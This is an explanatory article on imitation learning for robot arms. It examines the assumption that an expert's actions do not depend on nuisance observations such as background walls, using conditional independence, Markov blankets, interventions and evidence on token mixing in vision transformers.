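# The assumption that expert actions do not depend on irrelevant observations in imitation learning

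## Imitation learning and conditional independence

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to do a task from records of someone else, called the expert, doing it. In robotics, the expert is usually a person who steers a robot arm by remote control while cameras and sensors record the scene and the movements. Much of the theory of such robots assumes that, for a given instruction, the only things in view that affect the expert's action are the robot's own body and the objects and surfaces needed for the task. If the wall were repainted, for example, the expert would still move the arm the same way. This is a claim about probabilities, so stating it precisely requires some terms from robot learning and statistics.

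### Demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action given what the system observes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as trying to approximate an expert's policy from data the expert provides, where the expert may be a person, an algorithm or several agents. The classic form of data is the demonstration, which pairs each situation the expert met with the action the expert took.

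The expert policy is written π*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses that π* can be any policy and need not be optimal, despite the star. π* is also an idealisation. Real data come from a demonstrator, which is a person or program, and whether the demonstrator behaves as π* does is an empirical question.

Behaviour cloning is the oldest way to learn from demonstrations. It goes back to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that mapped camera input directly to control commands. The method treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the learner receives an observation o and an instruction L and predicts the demonstrator's action a. The usual yardstick is the log loss. Write π_θ for the learner's policy, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of a neural network. Training searches for the θ that minimises

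E[ −log π_θ(a | o, L) ],

which is the average, over the demonstrations, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the action the demonstrator took.

If a demonstrator in a given scene grips a cup by the handle 70% of the time and by the rim 30% of the time, a learner that predicts 70/30 has an expected log loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if it predicts 50/50 and to 0.76 if it predicts 90/10. In general, the loss is lowest when the learner's predictions match the demonstrator's frequencies. This is because the expected log loss is the sum of the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which the learner cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero only when they agree. If the objective instead counted wrong predictions, the best strategy would be to predict the handle every time, and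 the learned policy would never grip the rim. Foster and colleagues describe both objectives and base their analysis on the log loss, which also suits experts who act at random.

The 70/30 split never appears in the data. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, the learner gets only the action the expert chose, with no record of how likely the alternatives were. To recover the frequencies, it has to pool many situations, and since no two camera frames are identical, it has to treat some different frames as the same situation. The assumption about the expert determines which differences it may ignore.

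In cloning, unlike in most supervised learning, a model's mistakes can change the inputs it receives next. A robot that reaches a centimetre too far may then see a scene that no demonstrator produced, and err further. This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Another kind occurs when the surroundings change, for example when a wall is repainted.

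### From camera image to movement

These robots mostly run vision-language-action models. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), developers make such a model by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the line from RT-2, the first such model, to present systems, most of which have three to seven billion parameters. The model takes in a written instruction, camera images and usually readings of the robot's joints, most often for the current moment only. It returns an action chunk, a short run of future actions. The policy has the form π(a | o, L), where L is the instruction and o is all the other input. The instruction is separate because the same table calls for different movements under "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the bottle".

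A language model processes tokens, the units into which software splits its input, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Images must also be converted into tokens. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) describes a common scheme in which software divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A visual encoder turns each patch into a token, and the language model processes these together with the tokens of the instruction, which typically number about a tenth as many. *M2Tok* (2026) uses the same grid and joins text, robot state, image and action tokens into a single sequence. Patches showing a wall have the same format as patches showing a cup, and nothing in that format labels the wall as irrelevant.

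Some models predict actions as tokens and can use the log loss directly, while others produce continuous movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) states its goal as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated chunk given the observation and instruction, then trains the part that generates movements by flow matching. Flow matching blends a demonstrated chunk with random noise and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise towards the chunk. To generate movements, the model starts from pure noise and takes five steps along the directions it predicts. Its output is still a random choice of action given o and L, so the assumption can apply in the same way.

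The datasets used to train these models have grown quickly. Kadam and Parsa report that π0, an influential earlier model, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from remotely controlled robots. Xiaomi's model was trained on more than 100,000 hours of data that people recorded with handheld grippers, without a robot. Learning from demonstrations remains the dominant approach to robot control, as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) observes, but it now competes with general-purpose models that control a robot without robot-specific training. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* gave 14 of its simulated tasks to an agent built on one of these general-purpose models.

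### The red cup

For example, a robot arm at a table might be told to "pick up the red cup". The cup rests on a coloured mat, with a bottle nearby and a wall with a window behind the table. The theory divides the robot's observations into action variables, which show the robot itself; support variables, which show the objects and physical surfaces the task needs; and nuisance variables, which cover everything else.

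| Part of the scene | Kind of variable |
|---|---|
| Arm and gripper, including joint readings | Action |
| Red cup: position, shape, colour | Support |
| Tabletop, and the mat as the surface under the cup | Support |
| Colour of the mat | Nuisance |
| Bottle, so long as it stands clear of the arm's path | Nuisance |
| Wall, window and the light coming through it | Nuisance |

The mat appears twice because the gripper may have to adjust for its height but never for its colour. The cup's colour counts as support because the instruction mentions it. If a blue cup were also on the table, colour would determine which cup to lift.

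Let U stand for the action and support variables together, which are the relevant variables, and V for the nuisance variables.

### Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, when Pr(A | B, C) = Pr(A | C). Anyone who knows C learns nothing more about A from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also gives the older phrase, that C "screens off" B from A.

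Suppose a demonstrator records half of the red-cup demonstrations on sunny mornings and half after dark. The cup happens to be on the left side of the table in 80% of the morning recordings but only 20% of the evening ones, and the arm always reaches for the cup. Across the whole dataset, a bright window therefore predicts a reach to the left with 80% accuracy. But among the recordings with the cup on the left, the arm always reaches left, whether the window is bright or dark. Given the cup's position, the reach is independent of the window's brightness.

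With this the assumption fits on a line:

π*(a | U, V, L) = π*(a | U, L).

Given the relevant variables and the instruction, the nuisance variables do not change the probability of any action. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption in similar terms. The window and the reach can be correlated in the data, as they strongly are in the example, but the equation requires that correlation to disappear once U is known.

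A related notion is the Markov blanket of a variable, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, define as the minimal set of other variables that makes it conditionally independent of all the rest. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) also defines the blanket as minimal. Some writers call any sufficient set a blanket and a minimal one a "Markov boundary", the term used in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

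Calling U the Markov blanket of the action is a stronger claim than the equation, which only requires U to be sufficient. The blanket must also contain nothing superfluous. If U included a tabletop that never influenced any movement, the equation would still hold, but U would not be the Markov blanket. A minimal set also need not be unique. If the cup's reflection in the window were sharp enough to determine the cup's position, either the cup or its reflection could supply that information, and the probabilities alone would give no reason to choose one over the other.

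Holding a variable fixed can also create a dependence. Averin and colleagues note that two independent causes of the same effect become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose the demonstrator's choice of grip is independent of glare from the window, but a rim grip fails whenever there is glare. If someone deletes the failed demonstrations, every remaining rim grip comes from a recording without glare. Glare then predicts the grip in the remaining data, even though it did not influence the demonstrator's choice.

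### Observing a variable and setting it

Observing a variable X means learning the value that its usual causes produced. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, overriding those causes but leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Bananas do not cause migraines, but her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats one, against 12% on other days, because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency. If something outside this chain of causes determines whether she eats a banana, the chance is 26% either way. The gap can be even wider. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the smallest case, in which a hidden cause that occurs with probability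 p switches X and Y on together. Observing that X is on makes Y certain, but switching X on by hand leaves the probability of Y at p.

The window example is similar to the banana example. When the window is bright, the chance of a reach to the left is 80%. If someone hangs a blackout curtain or puts a lamp behind the glass, the chance is 50% however the window looks, because neither the curtain nor the lamp moves the cup.

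Even with U held fixed, the recorded actions can depend statistically on V when V does not cause them. If the demonstrator is tired in the evenings and moves more slowly, a dark window predicts slow movement even among recordings with identical cups and arm positions. The actions are then not conditionally independent of V, although drawing the curtain at noon would not slow the demonstrator down. The dependence comes from fatigue, which the cameras did not record. Conditional independence also does not determine the direction of causation. Averin and colleagues show that a chain from X through Z to Y implies the same independence as a common cause Z of both X and Y, so the two cannot be distinguished using data of this sort.

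The equation for π* can be read as a statement about what happens when we set V ourselves. π* is a rule that gives a distribution over actions for any scene, including scenes that never occurred. If we change V and hold U and L fixed, that distribution stays the same. A dataset, however, contains only observations of the combinations of cups and windows that the demonstrator happened to record.

### Why anyone wants the assumption

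The assumption is attractive because it could help a policy generalise. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, and demonstrations cannot cover every background a robot will meet. If the expert's rule ignores V and the learned policy matches that rule everywhere, a new background does not change the robot's actions. This could greatly reduce the data needed. Twenty cup positions and fifty backgrounds make a thousand combinations, but a learner that ignored the background would need to master only the twenty positions.

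The assumption also gives engineers a standard for judging a policy. If the right action never depends on the wall, then a policy whose movements change with the wall has learned something that was not in the expert's rule. Engineers can look for this fault without first working out the ideal movement. But the equation constrains only the expert. In the red-cup recordings, the brightness of the window predicts the reach four times out of five, so a network trained on them can learn to rely on that cue even if the demonstrator never looked at the window.

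## The assumption and its premises

Zhang and colleagues state the assumption most explicitly. They wanted to measure how much a robot policy relies on the wrong parts of its camera images, and they use the ideal expert as the standard for deciding which parts are wrong. Their argument consists of one definition and two propositions.

The definition divides the set Ω of image tokens into the three non-overlapping groups from the red-cup example: Ω_act for the robot, Ω_sup for the task's objects and surfaces, and Ω_nuis for the nuisances. The paper describes nuisances as "elements that do not physically interact with the task". The division depends on the instruction and on π*, so a bottle can be a nuisance under one instruction and a task object under another.

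Proposition 4.3, in the paper's numbering, states that

π*(a | X_Ω) = π*(a | X_act, X_sup),

where X stands for the content of the tokens in each group. This is the earlier equation for a fixed instruction, with X_act and X_sup in the role of U. Proposition 4.4 adds that Ω_act and Ω_sup together are the Markov blanket of the action, a term that the paper, too, reserves for a minimal set.

Zhang and colleagues prove neither proposition. In a paragraph of "theoretical rationale", they repeat that the two groups contain all the information needed to determine the optimal action, then conclude that any dependence of a learned policy on Ω_nuis is a "causal hallucination". The derivations in the paper's appendix concern its measurement method. One shows that a score based on random masking of the image has the right expected value. The other shows that the squared difference between two predicted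 actions is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, provided that both are Gaussian with the same fixed spread. Both derivations would hold even if the expert's actions depended on Ω_nuis.

The propositions therefore assume that the image divides cleanly into three parts and that the tokens keep those parts separate. They also assume that the expert does not use the nuisance part (exclusion) and that the other parts are enough to account for the action (sufficiency). Finally, they assume that the ideal expert reasonably represents whoever produced the data.

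### Definition or empirical claim

If Ω_nuis simply meant the tokens that π* ignores, Proposition 4.3 would be true by definition and need no proof. If the expert turned out to use a token in Ω_nuis, we would move that token out of the set, and the equation would still hold. Zhang and colleagues invite this reading when they define the partition relative to the ideal expert.

But they also describe nuisance elements as things that do not physically interact with the task. On that reading, the proposition is a claim about the world that could be false. Suppose the instruction is "load the machine", and the machine has a lamp that turns green when it is ready for a new part. The lamp does not physically interact with the task, but a competent operator waits for it to turn green. The lamp is therefore a nuisance under the physical definition, and Proposition 4.3 fails. If relevance instead depends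 on what the expert uses, the lamp is relevant and the proposition holds, but nobody can apply it without first finding out what the expert looks at. An obstacle that the arm has to steer around raises a similar difficulty.

The paper's measurements depend on the physical reading, or something close to it. Zhang and colleagues replayed each demonstration in a simulator, which marked the areas of every frame that belonged to the robot, to the task's objects and supports, and to everything else. The simulator can identify a jar but has no access to π*, so its markings follow the physical reading, while the certainty of the proposition comes from the other reading. This may matter little in the tasks they used, since the two readings probably pick out nearly the same pixels when the job is to close a jar on a bare simulated table. The difference matters more in a workshop or a kitchen, where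 people respond to lamps, labels and dials that the arm never touches.

### A clean split into three

A wall occupies one region of the image, but lighting affects pixels throughout it, so dimming a lamp changes the cup's pixels as well as the wall's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for pixels and define their partition over tokens to avoid it. But a token for the cup starts as a patch of the cup's pixels, including their brightness, so X_sup contains a good deal of information about the lighting and about the colour of any mat under the cup. The equation for the expert can still hold, but a learned policy that used only the robot and support tokens could move differently when someone switched on a lamp.

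Edges are another difficulty. On a grid of 14 × 14 pixel patches, a cup that fills a 70 × 70 pixel square but isn't aligned with the grid touches 36 patches. Sixteen of them show only the cup. The other 20 also show some of the table or wall, so any rule for assigning them is a convention.

Even when observations can be reasonably split into relevant and irrelevant parts, someone has to find the split. *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) trained robots on demonstrations in which software had replaced the background, which required knowing which pixels to keep. A person draws boxes around the relevant items in one frame per task, and software extends the labels to all other frames. On two tasks, robots trained this way succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 55% when an object detector chose the regions unaided and 75% when annotations covered every frame. With only 40 trials per condition,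 the difference between 68% and 75% is about three trials. The improvement over the unaided detector is somewhat firmer evidence that errors in identifying the relevant regions carry over into the policy.

### Whether tokens keep the parts separate

Zhang and colleagues justify their choice of tokens by claiming that objects are "spatially disentangled" in token space, so that a token located on the wall describes the wall. They offer no evidence for this, and the design of the encoders gives reason to doubt it. The usual image encoder is a vision transformer, in which each token can take in information from all the others at every layer. A token that starts as a description of a patch of wall may therefore describe something quite different after a few dozen layers.

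*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. In the largest version of DINOv2, about 2.4% of tokens were outliers, with a norm (the length of the token as a vector) roughly ten times that of the rest. The outliers appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in uniform background. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what they contained. The models recovered a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers revealed far more about the whole picture, so a token on blank sky could identify an aircraft elsewhere in it. On a test of recognising aircraft types, a classifier was right 17.1% of the time when given one ordinary token and 79.1% of the time when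 given one outlier.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the outliers disappeared.

The effect varies between encoders. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the single-token test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

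| Encoder | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

Outliers have little or no advantage in Swin and PVT, which are hierarchical encoders that process the image at several scales. In every encoder, one randomly chosen ordinary token was enough to identify the image's category at least half the time. The figures for ordinary tokens are therefore hard to reconcile with strict separation, in which each token describes only its own patch. They do not measure leakage into the background, however, because some of those tokens will have come from the object itself.

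Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5, a policy that uses an encoder called SigLIP. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports outliers in the middle layers of one version of SigLIP. Removing the foreground from the images barely changed how these outliers grew from layer to layer. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the problem substantially more severe in SigLIP2, the successor model, whose released versions have no trained registers. These results make mixing likely in the robot's encoder but do not establish it, because the SigLIP experiment tracked the outliers' size and not their content, and fine-tuning on robot data may change what tokens store.

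According to *DINOv3* (2025), registers eliminated the outliers in an encoder with seven billion parameters, where the outliers had appeared mostly in the background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and describes a remedy that needs no retraining. Ordinary tokens still exchange information under either remedy.

Mixing does not directly refute Proposition 4.3. If a wall token holds a copy of the cup's position, the cup's own tokens still give that position, so the wall token adds nothing. A problem arises when information leaves its original place. Outliers lose detail about their own patch, and they form on uniform surfaces such as a bare tabletop, which belongs to Ω_sup.

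The more serious problem with stating the assumption in terms of tokens is that it leads to wrong conclusions about learned policies. A policy that reads the cup's position from a wall token is using information about the cup, yet Zhang and colleagues' rule classes it as hallucinating. A policy that reads only cup tokens would not be classed as hallucinating, even if those tokens also carried information about the wall's colour that altered its movements. Stating the assumption in terms of cups and walls avoids both errors. It also describes the expert better, since a person steering a robot arm doesn't see tokens.

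de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, were more careful about separation. They assume it at the start, then treat it as something to build and test. For video games they trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. They also tested what happens without separation, in a toy problem where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The learner received three numbers, one of them a nuisance variable, and had to work out which ones the expert used. De Haan and colleagues then rotated the three numbers so that each became a blend of all three. The learner's score fell from −137 to −145 when it learned by trying out policies, and from −140 to −165 when it learned by querying the expert (closer to zero is better). The drop is modest in one case, but this was a problem with only three variables.

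### Exclusion

Exclusion is the premise that changing V alone does not change π*, and the usual argument for it is that the expert is optimal. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduce *SeMAIL*, a method for imitation from videos with moving backgrounds, write that expert policies are optimal and therefore unaffected by distractors. Zhang and colleagues seem to reason the same way when they refer to the information needed for "the optimal action".

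The argument has a gap, because there can be more than one optimal action. Suppose that gripping the red cup by the handle and gripping it by the rim work equally well. An expert who takes the handle when the window is bright and the rim when it is dark succeeds as often as one who always takes the handle. If V has no bearing on the outcome, some optimal expert ignores V, but it does not follow that all of them do. We could close the gap by stipulating that the ideal expert never uses V to break ties, but that would make the exclusion of V a matter of definition again.

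Wan and colleagues' experiments do not test the premise either. They placed videos of driving scenes behind simulated figures that walk, run or hop. The experts in these tasks were programs trained with TIA, a method designed to model the task and the distractors separately, so the experts' actions were largely built not to depend on the distractors. The good results show that the assumption is useful when it is roughly true by design.

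De Haan and colleagues show why checking exclusion from recordings alone can fail. In the hill-climbing problem, the expert's action depended on two of the variables but not on the third, which recorded the previous action. They measured how many bits of information each variable gave about the expert's action. They then repeated the measurement with the previous state and action known, as a standard causal discovery method would to separate causes from correlates.

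| Variable | Information about the action | With the previous state and action known |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Another cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| The nuisance variable | 0.654 | 0.027 |

If anything, the nuisance variable looks slightly more relevant than the causes. In this problem the previous state and action determine the present state, so once they are known, no variable adds any information. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner must intervene, for example by changing a variable and asking the expert what to do.

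### Sufficiency

Sufficiency means that U and L contain everything the expert's choice depends on, apart from pure chance. It can fail while exclusion holds, as it did with the demonstrator who was tired in the evenings. The missing information can also concern the task itself. If the demonstrator can see that the cup is full but the camera images don't show it, a water jug left out after each filling will predict a slow lift, even though the demonstrator ignores the jug.

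An expert can also rely on V without the data showing it. If the demonstrator watches the cup's reflection in the window instead of the cup, exclusion is false, because a distorted reflection would change the reach. But as long as the reflection is accurate, the recorded reaches don't depend on the window once the cup's position is known. So a test for conditional independence in the data can be wrong in either direction about whether an expert relies on V.

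The expert's memory causes a further problem for models that receive only the current observation. A person who has already looked in the left drawer and closed it will open the right one, but the current observation may not show that the left drawer has been checked.

### The ideal expert and the demonstrator

Proposition 4.3 concerns π*, but the learned policy comes from a demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues move from π* to the learned policy when they call any reliance on nuisance regions a hallucination. If the demonstrator slowed down whenever sunlight hit the table, a cloned policy that slows down in sunlight has copied its data correctly. We might still want to remove the habit, but the fault is in the demonstrations, not the learning. This affects the choice of remedy, because more demonstrations from the same person could remove a chance correlation but would only reinforce a real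 habit.

### What the blanket claim adds

Minimality in Proposition 4.4 is much harder to satisfy than sufficiency. Ω_act includes the base of the arm, which may be bolted to the table and never move, and Ω_sup includes corners of the tabletop that the gripper never approaches. If the expert's action does not depend on these parts, the proposition is false by the paper's definition.

Redundant camera views make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues used three cameras, which often show the same cup. If two views already determine the cup's position, its tokens in the third are unnecessary. The stated blanket also omits the instruction, which belongs there unless we hold it fixed.

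The paper calls its set a "causal" Markov blanket, although blankets include effects as well as causes. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If a camera frame catches the light just after the driver presses the pedal, the light is strong evidence of braking and belongs in the statistical blanket of that action, even though drivers don't brake because of it. The argument for ignoring the wall doesn't need Proposition 4.4, only Proposition 4.3.

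### Other formulations

Two further papers, *InSpire* (2025) and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), state the assumption in terms of hidden factors that generate the observation, such as the position of an object or the colour of the background. *InSpire* trains robots to answer a question about where an object is before they move. The table compares these two papers with the earlier versions and with *RoboAug*.

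| Work | What counts as irrelevant | Role of the instruction | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues, 2019 | Variables that do not affect the expert's action; the learner does not know which these are | None | Definition of a nuisance variable; separation of the variables is an explicit assumption |
| Wan and colleagues (*SeMAIL*), 2023 | Parts of the scene that change independently of the agent's actions | None | The split is an assumption; the expert's indifference to distractors is stated as fact |
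| *InSpire*, 2025 | Factors with no causal effect on the action | Part of the input that the factors generate | Assumption |
| Xing and colleagues, 2025 | All factors that do not causally influence the action, such as viewpoint and background | One of the relevant factors | The factors are an assumption; the equation is stated as ground truth |
| Wang and colleagues (*RoboAug*), 2026 | Everything not needed to determine the demonstrated action | Names the task, but is not an input to the policy | Modelling assumption, limited to certain changes |

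These definitions can disagree about the same object. A driver's actions change the brake indicator on the dashboard but not a traffic light, so *SeMAIL*'s split makes the indicator relevant and the light irrelevant. De Haan and colleagues treat the light as relevant and the indicator as irrelevant, because drivers respond to traffic lights and not to their own brake indicators.

The disagreement affects *SeMAIL*'s main theorem. Its proof assumes that once the relevant part of the scene is known, the action gives no further information about the irrelevant part. Because conditional independence is symmetric, the irrelevant part then gives no further information about the action, which is the earlier equation for the expert. As the traffic light example shows, this does not follow from a premise about how the scene changes without a further premise about how the expert chooses. Wan and colleagues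 concede that a distractor can become relevant in some conditions and leave that case to future work.

Besides the usual equation, p(a | u, v) = p(a | u), *InSpire* and Xing and colleagues both state that p(a, v) = p(a)p(v), meaning that actions and irrelevant factors are independent even without conditioning on u. This does not follow from the expert's rule, although *InSpire* presents it as a consequence. In the red-cup recordings, the expert ignores the window, yet a bright window and a reach to the left occur together in 40% of recordings, rather than the 25% that independence would give. The stronger equation needs an extra condition, such as independence between the relevant and irrelevant factors, and real datasets often violate it. Both papers attribute the failures they study to such violations.

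Xing and colleagues treat viewpoint as an irrelevant factor, which also shows why factors and image regions are not interchangeable. Moving the camera does not change where the expert should reach, but it changes where the cup appears in the image, so a policy has to account for the viewpoint to locate the cup. The edge of the table or a corner of the room may help it do so. A policy that uses those background pixels to locate the cup can still depend only on the relevant factors, although it would count as relying on nuisances if the image were partitioned by regions.

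Wang and colleagues make the most modest claim. They consider only changes to the scene that leave the ideal expert's action unchanged, and call this "a modeling assumption for the variations considered here". They count obstacles as relevant. This version is hard to refute because it covers only changes that someone has already judged harmless. Whether it holds for a given dataset depends on how well the person who drew the boxes understood what the demonstrator was responding to.

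## What counts as an irrelevant observation

Which changes to a scene are harmless depends on the definition of irrelevance, and several are in use. The wall behind the red cup might be irrelevant because its colour doesn't predict the arm's movements, because repainting it wouldn't change them, or because an arm could do the task well without observing it. Even in simple cases, an observation can meet one of these definitions but not another, so evidence that it is irrelevant in one sense may not be evidence that it is irrelevant in the others.

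### Prediction without use

Suppose the cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the expert always reaches for the side it is on. A window blind behind the table happens to be open in 90% of the recordings with the cup on the left and closed in 90% of those with the cup on the right. Let U be the cup's side, V the blind's position and A the reach, so that A = U and V matches U 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the blind can predict the reach with 90% accuracy. The reach has one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the blind removes 0.53 bits of it.

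As with the window, A is conditionally independent of V given U, but A and V are not marginally independent, so V helps predict A when U is unknown. A learner's log loss is 0.69 if it uses neither variable, 0.33 if it uses only the blind, and zero if it uses the cup. If the blind is easier for a network to detect than the cup, the network can achieve more than half of the possible reduction in loss without locating the cup.

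The condition missing from *InSpire*'s step from p(a | o, l) = p(a | u) to p(a, v) = p(a)p(v) is easy to see when the joint probability is written out:

p(a, v) = Σ_u p(a | u) p(u, v).

If U and V are independent, p(u, v) splits into p(u)p(v), and the factor p(v) comes out of the sum, leaving p(a). Independence of U and V is therefore sufficient for A and V to be independent, but it is not necessary. For example, if the blind were correlated only with the colour of the cup, and there were only one cup to pick up, A and V would still be independent.

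The equation in *InSpire* is better read as a description of a well-balanced dataset, in which someone has varied the blinds independently of the cups. *InSpire* presents it as a fact about the "true data-generating process", but the expert's rule only gives the probability of each action in a given scene. A joint probability of actions and nuisances also depends on how often each scene occurs, which the rule doesn't specify.

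Such balance is hard to achieve even when every dataset is balanced on its own. Xing and colleagues consider two datasets that have no values of u or v in common, such as recordings from two laboratories with different cameras and different object positions. Within each dataset, u and v are independent. After pooling, the camera view reveals which laboratory made the recording, and this narrows down where the object can be. They measure the resulting dependence by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1, and show that it equals

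4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. If each laboratory uses a single view and a single position, C is zero and the dependence is complete. With four equally common views and four equally common positions per laboratory, each of the four entropies is two bits, so C is 8 and the dependence falls to a third. With sixteen of each it is still a fifth. Variety within each laboratory therefore weakens the dependence but never removes it, because one bit, the identity of the laboratory, is always shared.

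Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on one instruction recorded from one viewpoint and another instruction recorded from a second viewpoint. When they gave the robot the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

A variable can be relevant even if it doesn't predict the action on its own. Suppose a worker puts a part in the left tray if its colour matches a signal lamp and in the right tray if it doesn't. The part and the lamp are each red or green half the time, independently of each other. Neither colour alone predicts the tray, but together they determine it. An engineer who checked each background item separately for a correlation with the worker's movements would wrongly classify the lamp as irrelevant.

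### What the data show and what the expert would do

Suppose the blind matched the cup's side in every recording instead of 90% of them. An expert who reaches for the cup would then produce the same recordings as one who looks only at the blind and reaches left whenever it is open. In both sets, the action is independent of the blind given the cup's side, as it was for the demonstrator who watched the cup's reflection. Only a scene that breaks the pairing, such as an open blind with the cup on the right, would distinguish the two experts. At a 90% match, about five of fifty demonstrations would contain such a scene, and only those five would provide evidence that the expert ignores the blind.

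*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) examines this gap for predictors in general. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same if someone had changed a spurious part of the input. Counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, but not the reverse. The paper shows that conditional independence does not limit how far a predictor can be from invariance.

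Choosing the right independence test also takes some causal knowledge. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves that an invariant predictor's output is independent of the spurious variable among cases with the same outcome when the input causes the outcome and a purely spurious correlation comes from selection, with no hidden common cause. Other causal structures imply other independences. In robot data, deleting failed demonstrations is a form of selection, while the time of day can be a common cause of the lighting and the cup's position. An engineer who knows only that lighting and position are correlated can't tell which test a good policy should pass.

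The assumption about experts does not require counterfactual invariance, however. Suppose an expert tosses a coin to decide how to grip the cup. With the blind open, heads means the handle and tails means the rim, and with the blind closed, the reverse. The expert takes the handle half the time either way, so the blind doesn't affect the probability of any action, and π*(a | U, V, L) = π*(a | U, L) holds. Yet for any given toss, the expert would have chosen differently had the blind been in the other position. The equation constrains only the probabilities under intervention. That is enough for imitation, because a learner can match those probabilities without reproducing how the coin determines each choice.

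In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use an interventional criterion to test robot policies. They call a change a nuisance if the robot can still succeed with the same action, and counterfactual if success requires a different one. Rewording the instruction or altering an object's appearance is a nuisance change, while swapping the positions of two objects is counterfactual. Nobody can apply this criterion from recordings alone, because it depends on what the task would require in a scene that may never have been recorded.

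Their analysis also shows how a relevant variable can look irrelevant. In LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, the demonstrations for one instruction usually follow similar trajectories. Two very different policies then fit the data: one finds the named object and moves to it, and the other uses the instruction to look up a familiar trajectory. The object's position matters to the expert, but it varies too little in the recordings for its effect to be visible. More recordings of the same kind don't help much. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the demonstrations to all of them, success rates after position swaps and goal changes stayed at least 34 percentage points below those on the original tasks.

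### Irrelevance that depends on the scene

The bottle in the red-cup scene is a nuisance only while it is clear of the arm's path. If someone slides it between the gripper and the cup, a competent operator steers around it, so its position affects the action. Zhang and colleagues list distractor objects as nuisances because they do not physically interact with the task. Read literally, their definition makes the bottle relevant only when the arm hits it, because a bottle that the arm avoids doesn't physically interact with anything.

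A better criterion is whether the bottle would get in the way if the arm moved as it would on an empty table. An obstacle then belongs with the support variables, and the equation for the expert still holds. But no object is permanently a nuisance under this criterion, because the same bottle can change category between two scenes, or within a single reach as the arm passes it. If people also keep a margin around objects that they would not have hit, a bottle matters in a region wider than the path itself.

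Statisticians call this kind of relation context-specific independence. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, define X and Y as independent given W in the context z when

P(X | Y, W, z) = P(X | W, z)

for every combination of Y and W that can occur with that z. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for all values of z, whereas the context-specific version requires it for one. Their example is a driver who chooses a speed according to the speed limit, the traffic and other conditions. In heavy traffic the limit makes no difference to the driver's speed, but on an open road it does.

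Suppose the training data leave out the speed limit, and half the recordings come from roads with a limit of 50 km/h and half from roads with a limit of 110. If the expert drives at the limit whenever the road is clear, a learner that minimises squared error will drive at 80 on both. A learner that minimises the log loss will pick 50 or 110 at random, which is no safer. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that such a driver could crash on a winding road or cause a jam on a motorway. In heavy traffic the same learner can match the expert, because the speed limit doesn't affect how fast the expert drives there.

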